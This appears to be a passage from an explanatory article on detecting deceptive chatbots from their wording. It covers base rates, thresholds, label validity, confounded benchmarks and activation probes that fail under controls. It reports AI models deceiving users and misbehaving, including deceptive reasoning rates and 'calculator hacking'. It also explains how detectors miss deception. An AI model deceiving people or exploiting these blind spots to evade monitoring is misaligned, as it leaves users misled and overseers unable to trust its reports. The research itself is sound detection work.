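Suppose IA-1 asks more questions and writes more words than IA-2, and both differences are one standard deviation above average. The questions multiply the odds that IA-1 is the deceiver by e^1.33, or 3.8, and the extra words multiply them by e^−0.61, or 0.54. If the odds started even, they are now about 2 to 1. If IA-1 also hedges more by the same margin, they rise to 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. This calculation assumes that the cues share a common scale and omits the terms for each chatbot's own averages.

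The regression fits all the weights together, which matters because cues overlap. For example, "Perhaps, but why do you ask?" contains both a hedge and a question. If the two usually occur together, counting each at full strength would count the same evasion twice, so the regression lowers their weights.

### Keeping each conversation in one fold

When researchers divide their data into parts, or folds, to train and test a classifier, they have to put all the answers from a conversation in the same fold. Otherwise, the classifier might be trained on three answers from a conversation with a deceptive chatbot and tested on the fourth. It could then classify the fourth correctly by recognising the subject or the chatbot's turns of phrase, which wouldn't help with a new conversation.

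*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Its AUC was 0.892 when recordings of the same person could fall into different folds, and 0.693 when each person's recordings stayed in the same fold. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), with 30 people and 20 segments of data from each, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 71.0% when each person's segments are kept together.

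Keeping groups together also shows how little independent data there is. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a study of classifiers that identify drones from radio recordings, points out that an estimate's reliability depends on the number of recordings, not on how many segments researchers cut them into. By the same reasoning, the detective game provides 415 independent examples rather than 2,269.

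Candussio and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the regression one row of averages per game. If someone played twice, their two games could still have landed in different folds, but a regression on four simple counts has little capacity to memorise a player. A classifier that reads the full text has much more capacity, so how the data is split matters more for it.

### Judging one speaker instead of two

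Signal detection theory can be used to convert accuracy on pairs into accuracy on one speaker. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among the theory's applications. In the simplest version, honest and deceptive speakers' scores follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is *d*′ ("d-prime").

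A judge with two speakers picks the one with the higher score. The deceiver's score minus the honest speaker's has an average of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The judge is right whenever this difference is positive, so

paired accuracy = Φ(*d*′/√2).

A judge with one speaker has to compare the score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold lies midway between the two averages, each average is *d*′/2 away from it, and

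single-speaker accuracy = Φ(*d*′/2).

A paired accuracy of 75.6% gives *d*′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.756), or about 0.98. The single-speaker accuracy is then Φ(0.49), or about 69%.

This figure is an illustration, since Candussio and colleagues did not test their cues on one chatbot at a time. The 4.2-point margin around their result alone gives the figure a range of 66% to 72%. Wixted (2026) says in *Signal Detection Theory* that real data often depart from the assumption of equal standard deviations. Scores based on hedges and question marks are also unlikely to follow a normal distribution closely, because most answers contain neither.

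The conversion also assumes that the two chatbots' scores are independent, although both faced the same detective in the same scenario. If the detective's questions make both chatbots hedge, the effect largely cancels out when their scores are compared, but it misleads someone who sees only one of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between the scores, single-speaker accuracy would be about 66%. The 69% estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although a longer conversation might give the detector more evidence.

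Manual methods for detecting human lies are about as accurate, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that researchers often consider this accuracy too low for sensitive real-life settings.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector flags 69% of deceptive conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 69% of honest ones (its specificity). It is run on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 (1%) are deceptive. It flags 69 of the deceptive conversations and 3,069 (31%) of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 69 of the 3,138 flagged conversations (2.2%) are deceptive.

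The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are deceptive:

| Base rate | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Flags that are right | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 3,097 | 0.2% | about 450 |
| 1% | 69 | 3,069 | 2.2% | 44 |
| 10% | 690 | 2,790 | 19.8% | 4 |
| 50% | 3,450 | 1,550 | 69% | 0.4 |

The detector's accuracy is 69% in every row. At a base rate of 1%, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a detector is useful.

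The last column gives what the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calls the false positive index. The report found that the base rate affects this index far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. Its example is a test with an AUC of 0.80, slightly better than the cues from the detective game, and a threshold that catches half of all deceptive people. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of those who failed the test would be deceptive, compared with 0.4% in a group of employees with one serious security risk in every 1,000.

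Much better detectors have the same problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts only 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, only 47.6% of its interventions stop an actual attack.

The true base rate for chatbots depends on what counts as deception. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use, and their chart shows rates of roughly 0.001% to 0.1% of answers. Estimates based on models' hidden reasoning are higher. According to the US think tank AEI, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's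 reasoning version. The assumed rate of 1% lies between these estimates.

Even a developer with access to the conversations can get a base rate badly wrong. OpenAI's researchers used conversations with an earlier model to predict that one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* sensibly recommends calculating the share of flags that would be correct at a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only important decisions, where deception is likely to be more common. The letting agency, for example, could check its chatbot's answers about damage and repairs but not those about parking.

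### What one hedge is worth

The same reasoning applies to a single cue. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the speaker is deceptive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the speaker is honest. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In the detective game, 29.8% of the deceptive chatbot's answers and 16.6% of the honest one's contained a hedge, so the likelihood ratio of a hedged answer is 29.8/16.6, or about 1.8. If the prior probability that a chatbot is deceptive is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. One hedged answer raises them to 1.8 to 99, a probability of about 1.8%.

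Four hedged answers appear to be much stronger evidence than one. If the answers were independent, four hedged ones would multiply the odds by 1.8 four times, or by about 10.4, and raise the probability to 9.5%. An answer without hedges is weaker evidence in the other direction, with a likelihood ratio of 70.2/83.4, or 0.84. Three of these almost cancel out one hedged answer, so a conversation with one hedged answer in four leaves the probability at about 1.1%.

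The figure of 9.5% is too high because answers in a conversation are not independent. If a detective asks about something the chatbot can't know, even an honest chatbot will hedge, probably several times in a row. Suppose that a fifth of conversations consist of such questions, and that in those the honest chatbot hedges 50% of its answers and the deceptive one 70%. To keep the overall averages the same, they would hedge 8.25% and 19.75% of their answers in the other conversations. Four hedged answers would then be only 3.9 times as likely from the deceptive chatbot, and the probability of deception would be 3.8%. If the first answer fully determined whether the other three contained hedges, the probability would stay at 1.8%.

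A flag from the 69% detector, which combines all the cues, has a likelihood ratio of 0.69/0.31, or 2.2, only a little higher than that of one hedged answer.

Bayes' theorem can also correct a regression's probabilities for a different base rate. *WOLF* (2025), a study of models playing Werewolf, measures whether their suspicions are calibrated, meaning that suspicions rated 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. A regression trained on single chatbots from the detective game could be well calibrated there and badly wrong elsewhere, because half of the chatbots in the game are deceptive. An output of 80% means that the evidence favours deception by 4 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%.

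### Setting the threshold by the costs

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more deception. Wixted gives an example from memory research in which two people distinguish familiar faces from new ones equally well (*d*′ = 2) but use different thresholds for calling a face familiar. One recognises 84% of the familiar faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other has a lower threshold and recognises 98% of the familiar faces, but also wrongly "recognises" 50% of the new ones.

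The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If *P* is the probability that a conversation is deceptive given its score, *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* is the cost of a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when *P* × *M* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *F*, or

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A score midway between the honest and deceptive averages is equally likely from either kind of speaker, so at a base rate of 1%, the probability that the speaker is deceptive stays at 1%. Setting the threshold there is therefore best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

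Suppose the letting agency pays £5 to have a conversation read, and finding a deceptive one prevents £250 of harm. *F* is £5 and *M* is £245, the harm minus the cost of reading, so a conversation is worth reading if *P* is above 2%. With the midway threshold, the agency would read 3,138 conversations for £15,690 and prevent £17,250 of harm, a gain of £1,560. If it raised the threshold to 2%, it would read about 1,170 conversations and find only 41 of the 100 deceptive ones, but its gain would rise to about £4,400.

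Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but catch very little:

| Threshold | Deceptive conversations flagged (of 100) | Honest conversations flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the averages | 69 | 3,069 | 2.2% |
| *P* above 2% | 41 | about 1,130 | 3.5% |
| Flags 1% of honest conversations | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Flags 0.1% of honest conversations | 2 | 10 | 15% |

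The last two rows rely on the extreme ends of the normal distributions, where the normal approximation is least reliable. Strict thresholds are also hard to set from real data. The detective game has 415 honest speakers, so a threshold that flags 1% of them would depend on the four with the highest scores.

The meaning of a 1% false positive rate also depends on what is being counted. *Did you lie?* tried to reproduce an earlier detector that reads a model's internal states, with a threshold that was supposed to flag 1% of honest samples. The researchers could match the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole samples. A similar confusion could arise with detectors based on wording. A detector that flags 1% of honest answers will flag about 8% of honest conversations with eight answers,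 if the answers are independent and one flagged answer is enough to flag the conversation.

### Reviewing transcripts and making accusations

A detector that makes many errors can still help choose which transcripts a person should read. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with time for 1,000 conversations would find about 10 deceptive ones by choosing at random. Reading the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations instead would turn up about 37, even though more than 96% of the 1,000 would be honest.

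An operator who uses the detector this way still can't treat the remaining conversations as safe, because 31 of the 100 deceptive ones would pass at the midway threshold. The National Research Council warned that relying on an imperfect screen could create a false sense of security and lead people to relax other precautions.

A false alarm does more damage when a penalty follows automatically. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two ways of using a lie detector while training a model. One sends flagged answers to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a false alarm only wastes effort. The other penalizes every flagged answer as a lie, so false alarms distort the training.

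Publicly accusing a system of lying requires much stronger evidence. To be 95% sure, starting from a base rate of 1%, one would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. In the normal model, that corresponds to a score eight standard deviations above the honest average, which would practically never occur. Even if other evidence had already raised the probability of deception to 50%, a flag at the midway threshold would raise it only to 69%.

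## Checking that a classifier has learned deception

A detector's error rates measure how often its output differs from the labels in the test data. If those labels mark something other than deception, the detector can be accurate without detecting deception. In the detective game, only the deceptive chatbot had instructions to divert questions, so a classifier could score well by recognising diversion.

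Recent tests suggest that this kind of problem is common. In a widely used set of true and false answers, six simple features of the wording distinguish true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715, mostly because the true answers contain more words such as "no" and "nothing". Lie detectors that read a model's internal states have similar weaknesses. Two that seemed to work well did worse than guessing once researchers used the same instructions for the true and false answers.

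### What each label establishes

Suppose the letting agency's chatbot tells a tenant that the flat has never flooded. Researchers could label this answer deceptive on any of four grounds:

| Ground for the label | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has the deceptive role | Which part it is playing | Whether this answer is false |
| Its prompt tells it to deny the flood | What the researchers asked for | Whether it expects anyone to believe the denial |
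| The flat did flood | The answer is wrong | Whether the chatbot knew |
| It reports the flood when asked neutrally | The answer contradicts what it says elsewhere | Whether it is trying to mislead or playing a part |

Roles and instructions are the easiest labels to get, because researchers write the prompts themselves. Most studies of wording use these labels, including the Werewolf study by Cui and colleagues.

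### Finding out what a model believes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that separates honesty from accuracy. If *S* is what a model states, *B* is what it believes and *T* is the truth, then

lie: *S* ≠ *B*; mistake: *B* ≠ *T*.

A lie also requires an intention to be believed.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without that pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief, so it can't count as lying. An LLM judge identifies the claim in each answer, and a program compares the claims.

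Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that only checked facts would have made the higher-compute models look more honest.

Ren and colleagues compared their automated labels with their own manual labels on a sample of 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. If the manual labels are right, even a perfect detector would match the automated ones only about 86% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a question meant to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, its reports agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

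MASK's labels are less suitable for studying evasive wording. MASK does not count a non-committal answer as a lie, and it does not measure omissions. Because the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. A classifier trained to separate MASK's lies from all other answers would learn to group evasive answers with honest ones.

### False answers that may not be lies

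Comparing a model's statement with its belief works only if the model takes the situation seriously and believes the same thing in both settings. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often can't be sure of either. They think researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

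One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described its own face and voice, as if writing a story. MASK would label this answer dishonest, although a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader.

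Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote a given prompt most likely had. Gemini often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications. GPT-4o's admissions of lying don't show whether it was deceiving or playing a role, because an actor would also admit after the play that a line was false.

Role-play is a particular problem for studies of wording because it changes the text itself. For example, a classifier could learn to detect stage directions instead of deception, since some of the lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected contain them.

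A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations.

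Some false answers may be little more than learned responses. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the model's behaviour adapts. Suppose a chatbot tells a prospective tenant that a property has never flooded, and the tenant then mentions having a surveyor's report on the flood. A chatbot that lied to get the tenant to sign now has a reason to admit the flood, while one that had simply learned to deny floods would probably keep denying it.

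Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for any statement that the model disbelieves, whatever its motive. They would still have to establish the belief.
- They could read the model's written reasoning. This is clear evidence when it contains a plan to mislead, but deception that the model never wrote down would count as honest.
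- They could train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Checking that the training worked takes the same methods as for any other model, although *Did you lie?* does use models whose beliefs the researchers had verified.
- They could study agents at work, whose actions may contradict their words. Such actions usually have several possible explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones. Nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic ones.

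### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

Even with correct labels, a classifier can learn something that tends to accompany them instead. TruthfulQA is a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, and its current version gives one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could tell the true answers from the false ones without seeing the questions. Its main result is about how an answer's text relates to its truth, not about deception, because nobody wrote the false answers to deceive a user.

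The program measured six features of each answer: its number of negations, whether it opened with one, its rate of hedging, its word count, its average word length, and its number of distinct words. A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. The researchers kept both answers to each question in the same fold.

They then carried out an ablation, which means removing part of the input and refitting the model to see how much worse it does:

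| Removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.715 |
| Hedging | 0.707 |
| Number, length and variety of words | 0.674 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |
| Only the word "no" | 0.660 |
| Only the word "not" | 0.690 |
| Only the word "nothing" | 0.693 |

Negation matters far more than hedging. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and none of the false ones. This is to be expected because the questions are about misconceptions. For example, a true answer to a question about what happens when you smash a mirror may well be that nothing happens. The classifier has learned a rule about the kind of question in the dataset, and that rule could fail elsewhere. It would classify the chatbot's "No, it has never flooded" as likely to be true.

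In TruthfulQA, unlike in the detective game, hedges are more typical of true answers, so a classifier trained on TruthfulQA would treat them as weak evidence of honesty.

Other benchmarks have worse problems. In HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the same six features reach an AUC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, a difference that *The Illusion of Progress* had already pointed out. HaluBench has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA.

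Namjoo and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing the pairs that contribute most to the leak. They give each pair *i* the score

*bᵢ* = Σ |*β*| × |*Δᵢ*|,

where *Δᵢ* is the difference between the true and false answers on a feature, in standard deviations, and *β* is the feature's weight in the regression. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pairs that it can without exceeding that limit. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528.

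The low AUC is expected, because the program removes pairs until the AUC is low. Other features might still separate the answers, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. The cleaning also changes the mix of topics, keeping 78 of the 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the cleaning is useful. The researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer, hedged and negative. The six-feature regression got every pair wrong. They also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, and the reversed cues misled some of these too. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the cleaned version. Cleaning clearly improved five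 of the nine classifiers. It made no clear difference on 131 pairs written without trying to control the cues.

### An early classifier based on style

These findings cast doubt on an early attempt to detect untruthful answers from their style. *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin, 2023) measured 220 features of GPT-3's answers, such as the variety of adjectives and the number of names. Its classifier was right 75.6% of the time on answers to TruthfulQA from the largest version of GPT-3. But 642 of the 836 answers were untruthful, so calling every answer untruthful would have been right 76.8% of the time. Candussio and colleagues also got 75.6% in the detective game, but guessing there gives only 50%.

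The classifier also failed on new data. After training on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it classified only 23.5% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly. It would have scored about 23.2% by calling all of them truthful, so it had probably learned little more than which label was more common in its training data. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 26.1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers often favoured one label, which they attribute to the small datasets.

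More data might have fixed that bias but not the problem with negation. Namjoo and colleagues analysed the benchmark's own answers, not GPT-3's, so their figures don't apply directly. But the questions are largely the same, and a truthful model would often answer them with "no" or "nothing". Even a classifier that clearly beat 76.8% might only have learned to recognise when an answer denies a misconception. It also couldn't have separated lies from mistakes, because the labels only recorded whether an answer was true.

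### Confounds in detectors that read internal states

Researchers also look for lies in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. The results concern only internal states, but similar confounds can affect classifiers that read text.

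Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant, even if the character would believe it. By the standards of Smith and colleagues, much of this may be role-play. The test therefore shows whether probes can detect statements that contradict the model's knowledge. Such a contradiction is easier to establish than an attempt to deceive.

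All the false answers came with a character's prompt and all the true ones with the assistant's, so a probe could separate them by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers under the character's prompt. They added three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
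- **Character's belief:** the prompt explains that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

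| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Matched answers from DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
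| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat probe's results hardly changed when both answers had the same prompt, probably because its training data already paired true and false answers to the same prompt. But it failed the compliance test almost completely, as if it had learned to detect disobedience. Only one of the earlier probes passed that test, and that probe ranked the answers backwards in other tests.

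For the new probe, the researchers added training questions on which the model had been told to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe's perfect scores on the three added tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounds. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three added tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers had the same prompt.

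A probe may also be detecting wording. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy with a classifier that used only the words in the answers. The word-based classifier's AUC was 0.84 to 0.97, at most 0.08 below that of the probes.

### Checks to run on a classifier

The order of these checks matters, because a later check can't repair a fault in how researchers collected the data.

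1. Match the prompts in everything except the secret and the permission to lie, as in the control suggested for the detective game. This catches a classifier that has learned to recognise some other instruction. Placing existing answers under a shared prompt helps only with probes, because the words of the answers stay the same. Researchers who study text have to generate new answers.

2. Add an honest group with a different role. The agency might have one honest chatbot that lets flats and another that arranges repairs. If the classifier separates these two as easily as it separates honest from deceptive chatbots, it may be recognising roles, as seems to have happened with the special roles in Werewolf.

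3. Remove single words and refit the classifier each time. This catches a result that depends on one ambiguous word, like *tai* in the Werewolf speeches. Researchers should also remove related features together, because one can make up for the loss of another. In TruthfulQA, dropping the feature for opening with a negation lowered the AUC by only 0.001, and dropping the count of negations lowered it by 0.074. Dropping both lowered it by about 0.12.

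4. Compare the classifier with one that uses only length. If the two do equally well, the other cues add nothing. On MedHallu, a set of medical answers, length alone gave Namjoo and colleagues an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features, so length explained much of the result but not all of it. When one label is more common, researchers should also check how well they would do by always choosing it, which would have exposed the problem with the GPT-3 classifier.

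5. Shuffle the labels. For each detective game, a program could toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two chatbots' labels, then retrain the classifier, and repeat this 1,000 times. All of a chatbot's answers in a game should keep the same label. The average AUC should be close to 0.5, and a higher one suggests that information is leaking from the training data into the test data. This check does not catch confounds. With shuffled labels, the TruthfulQA regression had an average AUC of 0.497 and a standard deviation of 0.017, so its real score of 0.715 was far beyond chance, even though it came mostly from negation.

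6. Hold out whole scenarios. Researchers could train on the email and bank games, test on the superhero games, and then rotate. This catches a classifier that has learned phrases from one story. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a mismatch between a detector's training data and the data it later judges can raise false alarms to impractical levels. A confound that all the scenarios share, such as the instruction to divert questions, will still get through.

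## Testing the cues on other models, languages and kinds of lie

Holding out a scenario shows whether a cue still works when the story changes. But a chatbot in everyday use may also differ from the ones in an experiment in its model, its language or its reason for lying. The strictest test is to fit a detector in one setting, freeze its word list, weights and threshold, and use it to score text from another setting.

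Few studies have tested whether cues in the wording of language models' lies hold up across other models, languages and kinds of lie, and the related evidence is discouraging. In a collection of human arguments with unusually careful labels, none of the usual cues distinguished insincere arguments from sincere ones. Detectors based on models' internal states did well on one kind of lie, but on another they rated the lies as more honest than truthful statements.

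### Three ways a cue can fail

A frozen cue can vanish, reverse, or keep working while its threshold does not. Take the 69% detector based on the detective game, with its threshold midway between the honest and deceptive averages:

| In the new setting | AUC | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.76 | 69% | 31% |
| The cue vanishes | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
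| The cue reverses | 0.24 | 7% | 31% |
| All scores rise | 0.76 | 93% | 69% |

In the last row, every chatbot scores one standard deviation higher than before, perhaps because the new model hedges more whether or not it is lying. The detector ranks deceptive chatbots above honest ones as often as it used to, but it now flags most of the honest ones. Researchers can correct this by collecting honest conversations with the new model and moving the threshold. They also need known lies from the new setting to find out whether the cue has reversed, and no adjustment will help if it has vanished.

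A change of language can cause any of these problems. Candussio and colleagues tested one model in one language, and applying their detector to English would first require translating its 19 Italian hedges. Some cues also depend on culture. According to research that Velutharambath and colleagues cite, liars from individualistic cultures use fewer first-person pronouns than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivistic cultures use more. People writing in a second language tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts even when they are honest. A model that writes Romanian less well than English could look deceptive in Romanian for the same reason.

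Researchers who study human lies seldom check for transfer either. Loconte and colleagues found that only 24% of classifiers had been tested on independent data, and that 82% of reports used English texts. New data on the same subject is also a fairly easy test. The word "Chicago", for example, would presumably not help detect fake reviews of hotels in Rome. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a language model turned predictive words into broader patterns of language, and these patterns still worked on new data in the same domain.

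### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Velutharambath and colleagues built DeFaBel, three collections of short arguments labeled by what the writer believed, regardless of the facts. The topics are common misconceptions, such as the idea that camels store water in their humps. For the first German collection, participants argued for a given statement and then reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement.

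This has a weakness, because people who argue for something may come to believe it. The researchers therefore recorded beliefs first for a second German collection and an English one. Each participant looked at five pairs of opposing statements, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave a reason. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers told them that readers on a public forum would judge how convincing the arguments were. The two collections contain 968 German texts and 804 English ones, half of them deceptive.

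None of the 63 cues measured in the English texts correlated significantly with deception after correction for the number of tests, and neither did any of the German cues. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, had already tested 128 cues on the first German collection with the same result. Without the correction, 13 of the 128 were significant, but about six would be expected by chance.

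For comparison, the researchers measured the same cues in four older English datasets, three of which are shown in the table. A positive correlation means the cue was more common in truthful texts. An asterisk marks results that were significant after correction.

| Cue | DeFaBel, English | Opinions on issues such as abortion | Plans for the coming week | Single sentences on any topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
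| Number of words | −0.09 | +0.25* | +0.11* | −0.02 |
| References to oneself | −0.03 | +0.15* | +0.09* | −0.04 |
| Words about thinking | +0.02 | +0.07* | +0.14* | −0.09* |
| Words of certainty | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.10* | −0.04* |
| Tentative words | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Words of certainty were more common in truthful plans but in deceptive single sentences, so a detector fitted to the plans would get this cue backwards on the sentences. Tentative words, the closest match to hedges, were not a significant cue in any of the seven datasets. Even the stronger correlations are modest. With equal groups and normally distributed scores, a correlation *r* converts to

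AUC = Φ(√2 × *r* / √(1 − *r*²)),

which gives 0.64 for the number of words in the opinions.

The null result for tentative words in the English DeFaBel texts has a 95% interval of −0.04 to +0.09. A hedging gap as large as the one in the detective game, which is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.16, is therefore very unlikely among these writers. DeFaBel is too small to rule out a gap like the one in Werewolf, which is equivalent to only about −0.02. The researchers correlated each cue with the labels across all the texts, but the test would have been more sensitive if they had compared the two texts by each writer, because that removes differences in personal style.

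### Classifiers that stopped working

Velutharambath and colleagues then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on topics that the training data did not include:

| Dataset | Always choosing the commoner label | Logistic regression on the cues | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, first dataset | 50% | 74% | 78% |
| Opinions, second dataset | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| Plans for the coming week | 55% | 62% | 70% |
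| Single sentences | 51% | 58% | 72% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| DeFaBel, second German | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| DeFaBel, first German | 57% | 58% | 57% |

The researchers retrained the classifiers each time, which makes the failure on DeFaBel more striking, because the classifiers had the chance to learn whatever cues it contains. The English test set has only 150 texts, so an accuracy of 53% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 61%. But cross-validation of the logistic regression on the other 654 texts gave only 51%. Too little training data probably doesn't fully explain the failure either, as the second set of opinions had just 800 training texts.

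Language models did no better as judges, because they tended to classify accurate statements as honest. For example, one participant believed that camels store water in their humps but argued that the humps contain fat. Mistral 7B classified the argument as truthful on the grounds that the information was correct. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were not substantially better.

Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier classifiers succeeded by learning peculiarities of their datasets. I find this plausible for cues that indicate lying in one dataset and honesty in another, but DeFaBel has peculiarities too. The researchers told participants to write 100 to 150 words and argue "clearly and confidently", and warned that evasive answers would go unpaid. This discouraged the differences in length, hedging and directness that a researcher might look for. The team also suggests that persuasive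 writing can hide deception, since a liar and a debater use the same techniques.

DeFaBel shows that long-studied cues can disappear when the labels and the task change, which is a reason for caution when studying language models. It doesn't prove anything about how models write, because hundreds of people with different habits wrote its arguments. A single chatbot's habits may be consistent enough to detect, and answering a tenant's questions is quite different from writing a short essay.

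### How closely generated lies resemble human ones

*Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) tested whether models can detect human lies and whether the models' own lies contain the same cues. It used open-weight models and texts in English, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Romanian, with separate Spanish texts from Spain and Mexico.

The researchers trained several detection models on a mixture of ten English datasets, then tested them on other languages without further training. These models usually did better than models given only a prompt, so some of what they learned from English carried over. The advantage was large in Dutch and smaller in the other languages. The Italian test was easier than it looks because its texts came from the same project as some of the English training data and covered the same kinds of controversial subject.

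For generation, the researchers asked one model, Gemma 2 9B, to write truthful and deceptive reviews and opinion pieces of about 160 words. It also rewrote human texts while keeping their original labels. The generated lies had many of the features that psychologists expect of human ones:

- They used more vague words, hedges and adverbs.
- They were easier to read, with shorter words and sentences.
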